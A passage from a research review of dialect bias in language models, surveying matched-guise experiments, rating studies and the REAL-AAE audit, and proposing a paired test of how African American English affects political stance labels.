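The best-known paired experiment adapts the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) applied the technique to 12 versions of five language models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, the preprint of their *Nature* paper.

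They put a tweet into an unfinished sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", which mentions neither race nor dialect. They then recorded the probability that the model gave to each of 37 adjectives, such as "intelligent" or "lazy", as the next word. Because small changes in wording can affect the result, they repeated this with nine different prompts. For n pairs of tweets, the association score of an adjective x is

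q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [ p(x | AAE version) / p(x | SAE version) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the SAE version, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the word more with AAE than with SAE. A word's general frequency cancels out of the ratio, so a word doesn't score higher just because the model uses it often.

Each of the 2,019 pairs consisted of an AAE tweet and an SAE version written by crowd workers. Hofmann and colleagues also ran an unmatched test on unrelated AAE and SAE tweets from TwitterAAE. For this test, they averaged an adjective's probability over all the tweets in each dialect and took the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages.

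The adjectives come from a series of studies, the first in 1933, in which Americans chose the traits they thought best described an ethnic group. GPT-4 associated AAE most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people and contained no tweet, its top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For the four models with complete rankings, the adjectives associated with AAE matched the human stereotypes from 1933 more closely than the stereotypes from any later study.

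These lists rank the adjectives but don't show how strong the associations are. To measure strength, Hofmann and colleagues subtracted the average score of the other adjectives from the average score of the 1933 stereotypes. This "stereotype strength" was 0.187 for GPT-3.5, meaning AAE raised the probability of a stereotypical adjective by about 21% relative to the others. For the four sizes of GPT-2, the increase was about 9% to 11%. The effect is consistent but moderate, and it would change a decision mainly when two answers are already close in probability.

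Hofmann and colleagues also tested decisions by scoring 84 occupations in the same way as the adjectives. The models linked AAE most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Across the models, occupations more strongly associated with AAE tended to be less prestigious, although this relationship was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5 alone (p = 0.3).

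For criminal verdicts, the prompt stated that a person was accused of an unspecified crime, quoted a tweet unrelated to crime as the person's statement, and had the model choose between "acquitted" and "convicted". The models chose "convicted" 68.7% of the time with AAE tweets and 62.1% with SAE tweets. GPT-4 had a larger gap, with 49.8% for AAE and 35.3% for SAE. In a second experiment, where the person had committed first-degree murder, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for SAE. Two of the smaller models, RoBERTa base and T5 base, chose death more often for SAE.

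These effects have the same direction in the matched and unmatched tests but differ in size. The table also includes a test in which the models judged whether the person's IQ was high or low.

| Decision | AAE, matched | SAE, matched | Gap | AAE, unmatched | SAE, unmatched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 67.6% | 59.1% | 8.5 points | 70.9% | 68.2% | 2.7 points |
| Sentenced to death | 27.3% | 24.3% | 3.0 points | 28.4% | 19.9% | 8.5 points |
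| Low IQ | 65.2% | 60.5% | 4.7 points | 70.7% | 59.9% | 10.8 points |

With unrelated tweets, the gap ranged from a third of the matched gap to nearly three times its size. Some of this difference may come from the two tests using different AAE tweets, but the results suggest that differences in content can hide or inflate a dialect effect. The experiment on tweets about Trump, Biden and Sanders compared only unmatched tweets.

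### Other explanations for the effect

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 react to any dialect, or to any text that looks wrong, the same way as they do to AAE. They measured stereotype strength for several kinds of text against an SAE equivalent.

| Text compared with SAE | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|
| Real AAE tweets | 0.097 |
| SAE tweets with random errors | 0.048 |
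| Stories converted to AAE | 0.029 |
| Stories converted to Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| Stories converted to Indian English | 0.006 |
| Phrases with an error foreign to AAE ("he am going") | −0.005 |

AAE had a stronger effect than either of the other dialects, and the effect of Indian English was indistinguishable from zero. Random errors had half the effect of real AAE. Hofmann and colleagues point out that some of these errors happen to reproduce features of AAE, such as a missing "is". They also found that the models had more trouble predicting the text with errors than the AAE tweets, so difficulty predicting the text cannot by itself explain the stereotypes.

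That is good evidence that AAE has an effect of its own, at least in these older models. But perhaps as much as half of the effect measured on tweets could come from nonstandard writing in general. Some of the political tweets labelled AAE look like ordinary SAE typed in a hurry, with "u" for "you" and no full stops, and none of the comparison texts was written that way.

Dialects other than AAE may also be affected. Kondapally and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which LLMs associated some German dialects with more negative traits than Standard German.

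Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight features of AAE separately, using short phrases such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking". All eight evoked the stereotypes. Habitual "be" had the strongest effect (0.111), the missing copula had about half that effect (0.058), and the missing "-s" in "she sing" had hardly any (0.013). In another test, sentences with at least three AAE features had more than twice the effect of sentences with one (0.069 against 0.029). A political tweet with a single weak feature would therefore be a poor test for dialect bias.

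Training with human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training, did not remove the effect. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. When the prompt named Black people, the average favourability of the top five adjectives for them rose from −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For AAE text it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference well within chance. Stereotype strength for AAE rose from 0.153 to 0.187, which was not significant either. These results show that this training does not reliably fix the problem, but one pair of models is not enough to show that it makes the problem worse.

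Evidence on newer models is limited. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) repeated parts of the experiment with 15 pairs of sentences. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to decide whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the AAE sentences and 8 of the SAE sentences. Phi-4 Mini chose janitor twice in each dialect. With so few sentences, the results mainly show that at least one model still had the effect in 2026 and that models differ a lot.

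### Tweets rated alone and side by side

Kondapally and colleagues used the same 2,019 pairs but asked for ratings instead of measuring the probability of adjectives. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a model that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which form six opposing pairs such as politeness and rudeness. Each model rated every tweet five times, and the researchers kept the most common score. Depending on the condition, the model saw either a single tweet or both versions together.

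To measure the gap on a trait, Kondapally and colleagues used Cohen's d:

d = (average of SAE score − AAE score) / (standard deviation of these differences)

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models rated tweets alone, nearly all the gaps favoured SAE, but most were small to moderate. For Llama, the gaps were below 0.5 on nine of the 12 traits. Articulation had one of the largest gaps, from 0.59 to 0.69 depending on the model, and determination had the smallest, below 0.2 for all three models.

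The gaps were generally wider when the models saw both versions together. DeepSeek-V3 changed most, and its d values rose by 52% on average. The table shows average side-by-side scores for six of the traits, with SAE first and AAE second.

| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.0-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
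| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |
| Aggression | 2.39 / 2.73 | 1.20 / 2.28 | 1.96 / 2.47 |
| Unsophistication | 2.03 / 3.29 | 2.57 / 3.23 | 2.70 / 4.11 |
| Incoherence | 1.93 / 3.14 | 2.80 / 2.22 | 1.84 / 3.24 |

GPT-4.0-mini's incoherence scores don't fit the pattern. They also conflict with the paper's statement that this model gave SAE lower scores on negative traits, so the two numbers may have been swapped.

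Most of the largest gaps are on traits related to style. Anyone who equates sophistication with formal writing will rate SAE as more sophisticated, and the models may have learned this association from their training data. All three models also rated the AAE versions as more aggressive, which matters more for stance detection because models can mistake an angry tone for opposition.

Some of the increase in the side-by-side condition may have other causes. The single-tweet prompt is only about the tweet's content, while the side-by-side prompt puts the scores under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2", which could lead the model to judge the writers. Llama also refused to rate 42% of AAE tweets and 39% of SAE tweets shown alone, but only 11% of the pairs. Kondapally and colleagues excluded refusals, so Llama's two conditions cover different sets of tweets. Two other Llama versions also favoured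 SAE, but the side-by-side prompt did not consistently widen their gaps.

A stance prompt normally contains one tweet, so the ratings of single tweets are the better guide to how dialect might affect stance detection. An analyst who puts several tweets into one prompt to save money may get results closer to those in the side-by-side condition.

Kondapally and colleagues also named the dialect alongside the tweet in some prompts ("This is a tweet written in…"). They report that this increased the bias. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, had found that models were far more positive when a prompt was explicit, but their explicit prompts named a race and showed no tweet. A model could easily have learned to avoid negative statements about Black people and still rate AAE as inarticulate when told that it is reading AAE.

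The effects of naming the dialect are also more mixed than in the abstract of the 2026 paper, which states that the bias "only worsens". In side-by-side ratings, naming the dialect widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. When tweets appeared alone, it narrowed them for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. Settling the disagreement would require showing models the same tweets with no label, with a dialect label and with the author's race.

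### When the rewriting changes the message

Translation drift is an unintended change in meaning or tone when someone rewrites a text in another dialect. It occurs in some of the 2,019 pairs used in both experiments. In one pair, an AAE speaker writes "I'm finna go to sleep", meaning that they are about to, but the SAE version is "I am finally going to sleep", which adds a hint of relief or impatience. In another, a casual use of the n-word becomes "a guy", so only the AAE version contains a word that a model might penalise in any dialect. The crowd workers who wrote the SAE versions also added missing question marks and full stops.

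The 15 pairs that Ullasci and colleagues used have similar problems. "I am exhausted after working all day" became "I be tired as hell after workin all day", which adds a mild swear word. The rewrite also changes the meaning, because habitual "be" makes the tiredness a regular state. Other pairs barely differ in dialect. One has "Things ain't easy" in both versions, and the only change is from "doing" to "doin".

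In stance detection, softening an insult could turn clear opposition into something ambiguous, and the model's change of label would then be reasonable.

Software that converts SAE to AAE by rule can drop an "is" or insert a habitual "be", but it misses much of the vocabulary and spelling that real writers use. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites two earlier studies in which synthetic AAE led researchers to underestimate dialect effects. Consistent with this, Hofmann and colleagues found that real AAE tweets had more than three times the effect of the converted stories in the same three models (0.097 against 0.029), although tweets and stories also differ in other ways.

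LLM-written AAE can err in the opposite direction. In the same 2026 paper, three native speakers read LLM continuations of 200 AAE posts and flagged 35% of the continuations as exaggerated, forced or stereotyped. A stance test built on such text would measure how models respond to a stereotyped version of AAE.

### The REAL-AAE audit

That paper introduces REAL-AAE, a corpus designed to separate drift from dialect. Gemini 3 Flash translated real tweets from TwitterAAE into SAE, then translated the SAE versions back into AAE. This produced 17,479 triplets, each with an original AAE tweet, an SAE version and a second AAE version. If a model gives the original and the second AAE version the same label, any drift that survived both translations probably did not affect its judgement.

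Six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters labelled the texts positive, negative or neutral. The audit's main measure is conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI):

cDGI = P(AAE label = SAE label | AAE label = back-translation label)

The cDGI is the share of posts that the model labelled the same in AAE and SAE, counting only posts whose two AAE versions also got the same label. The researchers computed it only on posts whose back-translation at least two of the three native speakers had judged to be natural AAE. Subtracting the cDGI from 1 gives the share of these posts whose label changed with dialect, which ranged from 13% to 48%.

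| Model | Label changed between AAE and SAE, all posts | Label changed, translation-stable posts | Back-translation got a different label although AAE and SAE matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 13% | 1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 19% | 17% | 3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 21% | 19% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 22% | 21% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 51% | 42% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 48% | 41% |

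The last column, calculated from the paper's other agreement figures, shows how inconsistent the bottom two models are. Even when they gave a post the same label in both dialects, they often gave another AAE version of it a different label. The published figures imply that Llama labelled the two AAE versions differently about half the time, nearly as often as it did the AAE and SAE versions, and the same is true of the DeepSeek model. Most of these two models' inconsistency is therefore a general sensitivity to wording, and the 13% to 21% for the other four models is a much better estimate of the effect of dialect.

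Even that estimate may include some drift. The translator could soften a tweet when it writes SAE, then make it coarser again when it writes AAE because it associates AAE with coarse language. If the two AAE versions got the same label and the softer SAE version got another, cDGI would count the difference as a dialect effect. In one example of softening from the paper, a writer's repeated, partly censored "bullshit" becomes "nonsense" in SAE.

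Another limitation is that cDGI measures how often a label changes but not in which direction. A check of the paper's translations gives some evidence on direction. The researchers ran a separate RoBERTa-based sentiment classifier, trained on tweets, on all 17,479 pairs. It gave the two versions different labels in 3,245 cases. The SAE version had the more positive label in 2,154 of these and the more negative one in 1,091. Either the classifier rates AAE as more negative than it is or the translations were more positive than the originals, and these numbers don't show which. In both cases, a model that infers stance from tone would be more likely to label the AAE versions "against".

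The audit also tested which dialect the models favor when predicting how a tweet ends. The researchers cut each tweet in two, gave a model the first part and compared the probabilities it assigned to the AAE and SAE endings. All six models assigned a higher probability to the SAE ending, even after an AAE beginning. The results were less uniform when the models had to pick an ending explicitly. After an AAE beginning, Phi-4 chose SAE 60% of the time, but Gemma 3 chose AAE 63% of the time.

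The researchers sorted the tweets into four groups by grammatical feature to find out which features produced the strongest preference for SAE. In every model, the preference was strongest for tweets with clause-level constructions, above all negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". A model can prefer the SAE version of a tweet and still interpret the African-American English version correctly, so this result does not prove that the models misunderstood those tweets. But negation often conveys the stance of a political tweet, so negative concord is an obvious feature to include in a stance test.

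### A paired test for stance

The closest experiment on stance detection tests for gender bias rather than dialect bias. In *Pro-Woman, Anti-Man?*, Li and Zhang (2024) built a dataset of 36,000 samples to test whether models consistently predict the same stance for one gender. Every model they tested tended to label sentences with male nouns "against" and sentences with female nouns "favour". They traced the bias to the underlying models and to the stance data used to fine-tune them.

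Experiments that vary gender show that a social cue can shift stance labels in a consistent direction, which experiments on personality traits and sentiment cannot show. But gender is much easier to vary than dialect. Replacing "father" with "mother" changes one word, while rewriting a tweet in another dialect can change its grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone at once.

A paired dialect test could start with real tweets about a politician, which AAE speakers would check to confirm they are in AAE. People fluent in both dialects would rewrite these tweets in SAE, keeping the same hashtags, insults and punctuation. They would also rewrite some SAE tweets in AAE. If translation makes a text milder, the SAE versions would be milder in the first set and the AAE versions in the second, so comparing the two sets would reveal the effect. Rewriting SAE tweets would also provide examples that are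 hard to find in real data, such as AAE tweets supporting Trump.

Two more versions of each message would rule out other explanations for a change in label. A second AAE wording would show how often a model changes its label when the dialect stays the same. An SAE version with hurried spelling and no full stops would separate the effects of dialect from those of careless typing.

Annotators who know both dialects would then label the stance of each version without seeing the others. Pairs would stay in the test only if both versions got the same label, which would remove the worst cases of drift, and that label would serve as the correct answer. The model would label each version in a separate prompt that mentions neither race nor dialect. The test would use several prompt wordings, both with and without "neutral" as an allowed answer.

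Suppose a model must choose between "favour" and "against" for 500 messages that support Trump, with these results:

| | SAE version correct | SAE version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AAE version correct | 365 | 25 |
| AAE version wrong | 45 | 65 |

Recall is 390/500, or 0.78, in AAE and 410/500, or 0.82, in SAE, so the equal opportunity gap for "favour" is −0.04. Only the 70 messages with different labels affect the gap. Its standard error is

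√(45 + 25 − (45 − 25)² / 500) / 500 = 0.017

and the 95% margin of error is about ±0.03, enough to distinguish the gap from zero. With 500 unrelated tweets in each dialect and the same recalls, the margin would be ±0.05, and the result would be inconclusive.

The example also shows that the rate of changed labels can overstate dialect bias. The model changed its label on 14% of the messages, but 25 of the 70 changes favoured AAE, so the net loss for AAE was four percentage points. If the model also changed its label on 10% of messages when one AAE wording was replaced with another, most of the 14% would be ordinary inconsistency. A complete test would repeat the calculation for messages against Trump, to show whether AAE pushes the model towards one label.

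No one appears to have published such a test for stance detection. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* compares 11 earlier resources for studying AAE, including ones for reasoning, text generation, personality traits and sentiment, but none for stance. The comparison is not exhaustive, so a smaller study may exist. The existing pairs would not be a good substitute, because both large sets consist mostly of casual tweets from 2013, and few of those are likely to take a side on a politician.

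## Why dialect might change a stance label

A paired test could show that dialect changes a model's stance labels, but not why. The model might infer the author's politics from the dialect, read AAE as negative in tone, or misunderstand it. Dialect might also have no effect, and people who tweet in AAE might just say different things. These explanations predict different patterns in an experiment with more than one target.

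| Explanation | AAE tweets about Trump | AAE tweets about Biden | "Neutral" answers in AAE | Same message in both dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model infers the author's politics | More "against" | More "favour" | Probably fewer | Gap remains |
| Model reads AAE as negative | More "against" | More "against" | Probably fewer | Gap remains |
| Model misunderstands AAE | Lower recall for both stances | Lower recall for both stances | More | Gap remains |
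| AAE tweets say different things | Any pattern | Any pattern | Any pattern | Gap disappears |

A model might infer a writer's politics from AAE, or it might read AAE as negative. Either would lead it to label more AAE tweets about Trump "against", so those tweets cannot distinguish the two explanations. Tweets about Biden can, because inferring politics would produce more "favor" labels and reading AAE as negative would produce more "against" labels. Tweets about Sanders are less useful, since he and Biden competed for the same nomination and a model could associate AAE with support for either.

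Several explanations can also be true at once. Suppose a model inferred the writer's politics from AAE and also read AAE as negative, and each effect shifted the labels of 5% of the AAE tweets. "Against" labels would rise by 10 points for Trump, while for Biden the two effects would cancel. A researcher who found a gap for Trump and none for Biden might wrongly conclude that dialect affects labels only when the target is Trump.

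### Inferring the author's politics

This explanation holds only if a model recognises AAE and associates it with a political side, and if that association influences the label. There is evidence for each step, but no known study connects all three.

Recognizing the dialect is the easiest step. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning found nearly every grammatical feature De Timmerman and colleagues asked it to find, and the matched-guise experiments show that AAE changes models' outputs even when the prompt does not mention the dialect.

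LLMs also associate social groups with political views. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes them as containing an implicit mapping from demographic signals to plausible beliefs and choices, and uses that mapping to reconstruct election results. LLMs can also infer political views from less direct signals. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B predicted whether users of Debate.org and Reddit were Republicans or Democrats. GPT-4o reached an F1 of about 0.6 on both sites from a single text on a non-political subject, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Combining its most confident predictions from each Reddit user's non-political comments raised the score to 0.80. The models were more confident about texts containing politicised cultural references, such as Tesla or Taylor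 Swift.

Lee and colleagues studied words and topics, not dialect, and they explicitly asked for the author's party, which a stance prompt does not. Their results suggest that one short text usually gives little evidence of its author's party. Individual AAE tweets would have to be much stronger cues to party than most short texts to change many labels.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers provide the best evidence that a political association can change a stance label. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and gave four LLMs five versions of each. One version named no party, and the others attributed the statement to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. The models classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration, which is effectively stance detection.

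Naming the Greens made LLMs 13.9 percentage points more likely to choose a "positive" label, and naming the Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to choose a "negative" one. These are cautious estimates. In the statistical model that matches an earlier study of human coders, naming the Greens raised the probability of "positive" by 46 points for LLMs and 22 points for people. The names of the two centrist parties also changed the LLMs' labels, but not the human coders'.

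Dialect should have a smaller effect on stance than a party name, because a model would first have to guess the author's politics.

### Reading AAE as negative

Toxicity and emotion classifiers often detect hostility in AAE where there is none, and newer LLMs show a similar tendency. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* reports results for 20 short messages, each written in both dialects. All 19 models labeled the AAE versions as angry more often, by an average of 15 percentage points, and 18 labeled them as toxic more often, by an average of 9 points. The anger gap was statistically significant in only nine models, but a gap in the same direction across all 19 is unlikely to be due to chance.

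The same study has evidence that the models react to more than the author's presumed race. In a separate experiment, the models read short biographies that differed only in the person's name. All 19 rated people with typically Black names as more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3 points on average, whereas AAE lowered hireability by 31 points. If the models had reacted to AAE only by inferring that the author was Black, both effects should have been in the same direction. The comparison is imperfect because the names belonged to people in the texts, while the dialect was the writer's own.

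An angry tone leads to a wrong stance label only if the model gives too little weight to the target. Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021), in *tWT–WT*, showed how easily this can happen. For each of six Twitter stance datasets, they trained one BERT classifier on the tweet and the target, and another on the tweet alone. Without the target, the correct label should often be impossible to determine.

The version without the target did almost as well. On SemEval-2016, its accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 73.8% with the target and 57.2% for always choosing the most common label. On WT–WT, a dataset about company mergers, both versions had an average F1 of 0.72 on the healthcare mergers, close to the human experts' 0.74.

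The classifiers could take this shortcut because few tweets in the datasets had different stances towards different targets, and because wording and tone predicted the stance. About a fifth of the tweets that denied that a merger would happen contained the word "block". In one dataset on rumours, 75% of the tweets labelled "deny" were highly negative in tone.

Kaushal and colleagues then built a version of the merger dataset in which the shortcut would fail. They added targets to tweets, including the negation of the original target, so a tweet supporting "the merger happens" also counted as opposing "the merger does not happen". When the model wasn't given the target, average F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.26, about what guessing would achieve. Even with the target, it fell to 0.51.

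The study shows that a model can score well on an ordinary stance dataset without using the target. It doesn't prove that LLMs ignore the target, because these classifiers learned their shortcuts from labelled stance data, which a zero-shot LLM does not have.

The negated targets could also separate the two explanations without any tweets about Biden. A researcher could ask for each tweet's stance towards "Trump winning the election" and, in a separate prompt, towards "Trump losing the election". If a model reads AAE as negative, it would answer "against" more often to both questions when the tweet is in AAE. If it infers the author's politics from the dialect, its answers would move towards "against" on the first question and "favour" on the second.

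### Misunderstanding AAE

Evidence that LLMs understand AAE less well comes mainly from reasoning tests, where the correct answer does not depend on anyone's view of the author. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 mathematics, logic, programming and planning problems in AAE. Other AAE speakers checked that the results sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that no essential information had changed. On average, the models solved 59.7% of the problems in SAE and 52.9% in AAE.

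GPT-4o's score fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, but about four-fifths of that drop came from the planning problems, which involve working out how long a set of tasks takes when some can overlap. Labelling a tweet's stance does not require following such long chains of instructions, so the overall drop probably overstates the problem for stance detection. OpenAI's o1, the only model tested that was trained to reason at length before answering, lost 2.6 points, and current models may lose even less.

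Some of the errors could easily occur in political tweets. Lin and colleagues list double negatives, as in "He don't take no breaks", among the features that cause structural ambiguity for models. If a model treated the negatives in "Biden don't do nothing for us" as canceling out, it would classify the sentence as praise. The same mistake would cause it to classify some tweets supporting Biden as criticism, so recall would fall for both stances.

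Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, found larger gaps with multiple-choice exam questions.

| GPT-4's accuracy | SAE | AAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 14.2 points |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 11.7 points |
| Science and mathematics | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.6 points |
| Symbolic and logical reasoning | 63.8% | 62.0% | 1.8 points |

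The other six models also did worse in AAE in every category. But an LLM wrote the AAE versions, using a list of 11 grammatical features, and 93.7% of the questions had kept their meaning after conversion back into SAE. Conversion errors could explain part of the gap, though probably not all 14 points in social science.

Zhou and colleagues also asked each model 100 of the questions ten times in both dialects. All seven models' answers varied more when the questions were in AAE. If misunderstanding affects stance detection, repeated runs should likewise produce less stable labels for AAE tweets. This prediction would be easy to check, and neither of the other explanations involving the model clearly makes it.

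Even in reasoning tasks, unfamiliar text may not fully explain why models do worse on AAE. Lin and colleagues added spelling errors and other noise to the SAE problems until the text was as hard for the models to predict as AAE. The two larger models in this test still solved fewer AAE problems than noisy SAE problems. Particular AAE constructions may mislead them, or they may respond differently to people who write in AAE.

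Misunderstanding would have to be common to produce a large gap in stance labels. Suppose a model's recall is 0.80 for both stances in SAE, and it fails to understand one AAE tweet in ten. If it must choose a side and guesses at random on those tweets, recall in AAE is

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.77

which is a gap of only 0.03. If it always answers "against" when confused, recall rises to 0.82 for opponents and falls to 0.72 for supporters. The result would then look as if the model read AAE as negative. Allowing "neutral" answers would help to reveal the difference, since a confused model could use that label instead of guessing.

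### Tweets that say different things

AAE and SAE tweets can differ in how openly they take a side. In *ConStance*, Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017) had crowd workers label tweets from the 2016 US election and estimated how the available information affected their answers. Even an ideal annotator who saw only the tweet would have labelled about 35% of Trump supporters "neutral", because the tweet did not reveal enough.

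Suppose 35% of a sample's SAE tweets are ambiguous in this way but only 25% of its AAE tweets are. A model that correctly labels 90% of the clear tweets and half of the ambiguous ones in each dialect would have a recall of 0.76 in SAE and 0.80 in AAE. Its recall would differ by 0.04 even though it treats the dialects identically.

The matched-guise effects appeared in paired texts, so differences in content cannot be their only cause. Such differences could still explain any gap between the dialects on political tweets.

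### What the FLAN result can settle

In the experiment on political tweets, FLAN was more likely to label AAE tweets as against Trump and SAE tweets as against Biden. This is consistent with the model inferring the author's politics from dialect. If it had only read AAE as negative, it should have labelled more AAE tweets as against Biden too. If it had misunderstood AAE, it should have had lower recall for Trump's opponents.

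But the match is weak evidence. If all the gaps were noise, a given model's "against" gaps would have the right signs for both Trump and Biden one time in four. With five independent models, at least one would match about 76% of the time. Differences in content could also produce the pattern.

The other models add little support. GPT-3.5 is much larger than FLAN and presumably has more information about how Americans vote, yet it had the smallest average gap. Dubreuil and colleagues also report each model's neutral answers only as a total for the dataset, so it is unclear whether neutral answers were more common in AAE, which would have suggested misunderstanding.

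### Does an accurate group average justify the label?

Even if a model does infer politics from dialect, one could argue that it is using real information, because Black Americans vote for Democrats by a wide margin. Pew Research Center's *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* (2025) covers validated voters, people whom official records show to have voted. According to The Liberal Patriot's *A Final, Comprehensive Look at How Trump Won in 2024*, Pew found that 83% of Black voters chose Kamala Harris and 15% chose Trump. In 2020, Trump received 8%, and the 14-point change in the margin implies that Biden received about 90%. (Pew later revised its 2020 estimates slightly, so published figures may differ a little.)

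These figures are about race, not dialect. Lin and colleagues estimate that about 80% of African Americans speak AAE. If the same is true of Black voters, Trump's 2024 share among Black AAE speakers could be anywhere from zero to 19%, depending on how many of his Black voters speak AAE. The figures also leave out AAE speakers who are not Black, and people who tweet about politics are not representative of voters.

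Suppose, though, that 85% of the people who write in AAE oppose Trump, and that a model labels 100 of their ambiguous tweets. If it labels them all "against", it will be right about 85 times. Judged on accuracy alone, a model that relied on the words would do better only if it could identify the author's stance in more than 85% of these tweets, which is unlikely when they are ambiguous.

All 15 errors, however, fall on Trump's supporters, and the model reports unanimous opposition in a group where 15% disagree.

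A more careful model would weigh the group average against the words, but it would still hold AAE authors to a different standard. Suppose a tweet's words alone make it 80% likely that the author supports Trump, which is odds of 4 to 1. The group average is 15 to 85. Multiplying them gives

4 × 15/85 = 0.71

or a 41% chance that the author supports Trump, so the model answers "against". If the same words came from a group that was evenly split, it would answer "favour". An AAE author would have to write something that was more than 85% likely to be supportive on its own to get the same label.

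Using a group's average stance to label tweets is especially harmful when the purpose is to measure opinion, because the results partly reflect that average instead of the tweets. Suppose support for Trump in a group rises from 8% to 15%, as it did among Black voters, and 40% of the group's tweets are ambiguous. If the model labels every clear tweet correctly and every ambiguous one "against", measured support rises only from 4.8% to 9%, and analysts miss 40% of the increase.

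The main reply to the argument from voting patterns is that a stance label should be based on what the text expresses. In their prompt, Dubreuil and colleagues ask for the stance of a "statement", not for a prediction of how its author votes. If the statement does not reveal a side, "neutral" or "unclear" is the accurate answer, regardless of how the author's group votes.

Defenders of the group average can answer that people never interpret text in isolation. In one tweet from the study by Joseph and colleagues, the writer says only that they are settling in for a presidential debate and hope to hear "an adult conversation". A supporter of either side could have written it, but the writer's profile mentions enjoying Hillary Clinton and progressive politics, so the tweet is more likely a dig at Trump.

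Context can also improve measured accuracy. Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, had seven LLMs classify posts from a political forum as left or right. With the post alone, accuracy ranged from 34% to 42.5%, depending on the model. Adding a summary of the author's earlier posts to the prompt raised accuracy to between 53.5% and 74%.

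However, Sucu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the post author's declared affiliation, even when nothing in the post indicated it. The summaries also included an explicit guess at the author's leaning. The improvement therefore shows that context helps identify the author's side, which is a different task from identifying the stance a post expresses.

The experiment by Joseph and colleagues shows that context can mislead annotators as well as help them. Crowd workers labeled 562 tweets under six conditions, from the tweet alone to the tweet plus the author's registered party. Workers who knew the party often saw a stance where the tweet expressed none. The researchers examined 90 tweets on which the conditions disagreed and found that these workers were often wrong because they paid too little attention to the text. Dialect is an even weaker basis than registered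 party for inferring a stance.

Seeing an author's earlier tweets helped workers slightly more than seeing the author's party. Joseph and colleagues trained classifiers on the labels from each condition and compared the classifiers' output with the researchers' own judgement of each author's stance. The F1 was 0.61 when workers saw only the tweet, 0.68 when they also saw the party, and 0.70 when they saw the author's two previous political tweets. Earlier tweets can show that a particular AAE author supports Trump, whereas a group average would always suggest that the author opposes him.

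The appeal to context therefore justifies using evidence about the individual author, but not guessing from dialect. Dialect can also legitimately be used to work out what the words mean. For example, a reader who knows AAE would understand the invented tweet "Can't nobody tell me Trump ain't for us" to mean that nobody can convince the author that Trump is not on their side, so the label is "favour". A model that cancels out the first two negatives would label it "against", as would one that relied on how the author's group usually votes.

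## Reducing the disparity and correcting opinion estimates

Researchers have tried to remove dialect bias by changing the prompt, the text itself, the model's training or its internal computations. No known study has tested any of these remedies on stance labels for AAE. The evidence comes from sentiment, toxicity and trait ratings, and from work on stance that didn't compare dialects. An analyst who only wants to know what share of a group opposes a politician can instead leave the individual labels as they are and correct the estimated share.

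### Telling the model to ignore dialect

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested an instruction to treat AAE and SAE as equivalent and to judge only the meaning. Across six models, the instruction raised the share of tweets with the same sentiment label in both dialects by 0.00 to 0.04. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it by 0.01 to 0.10.

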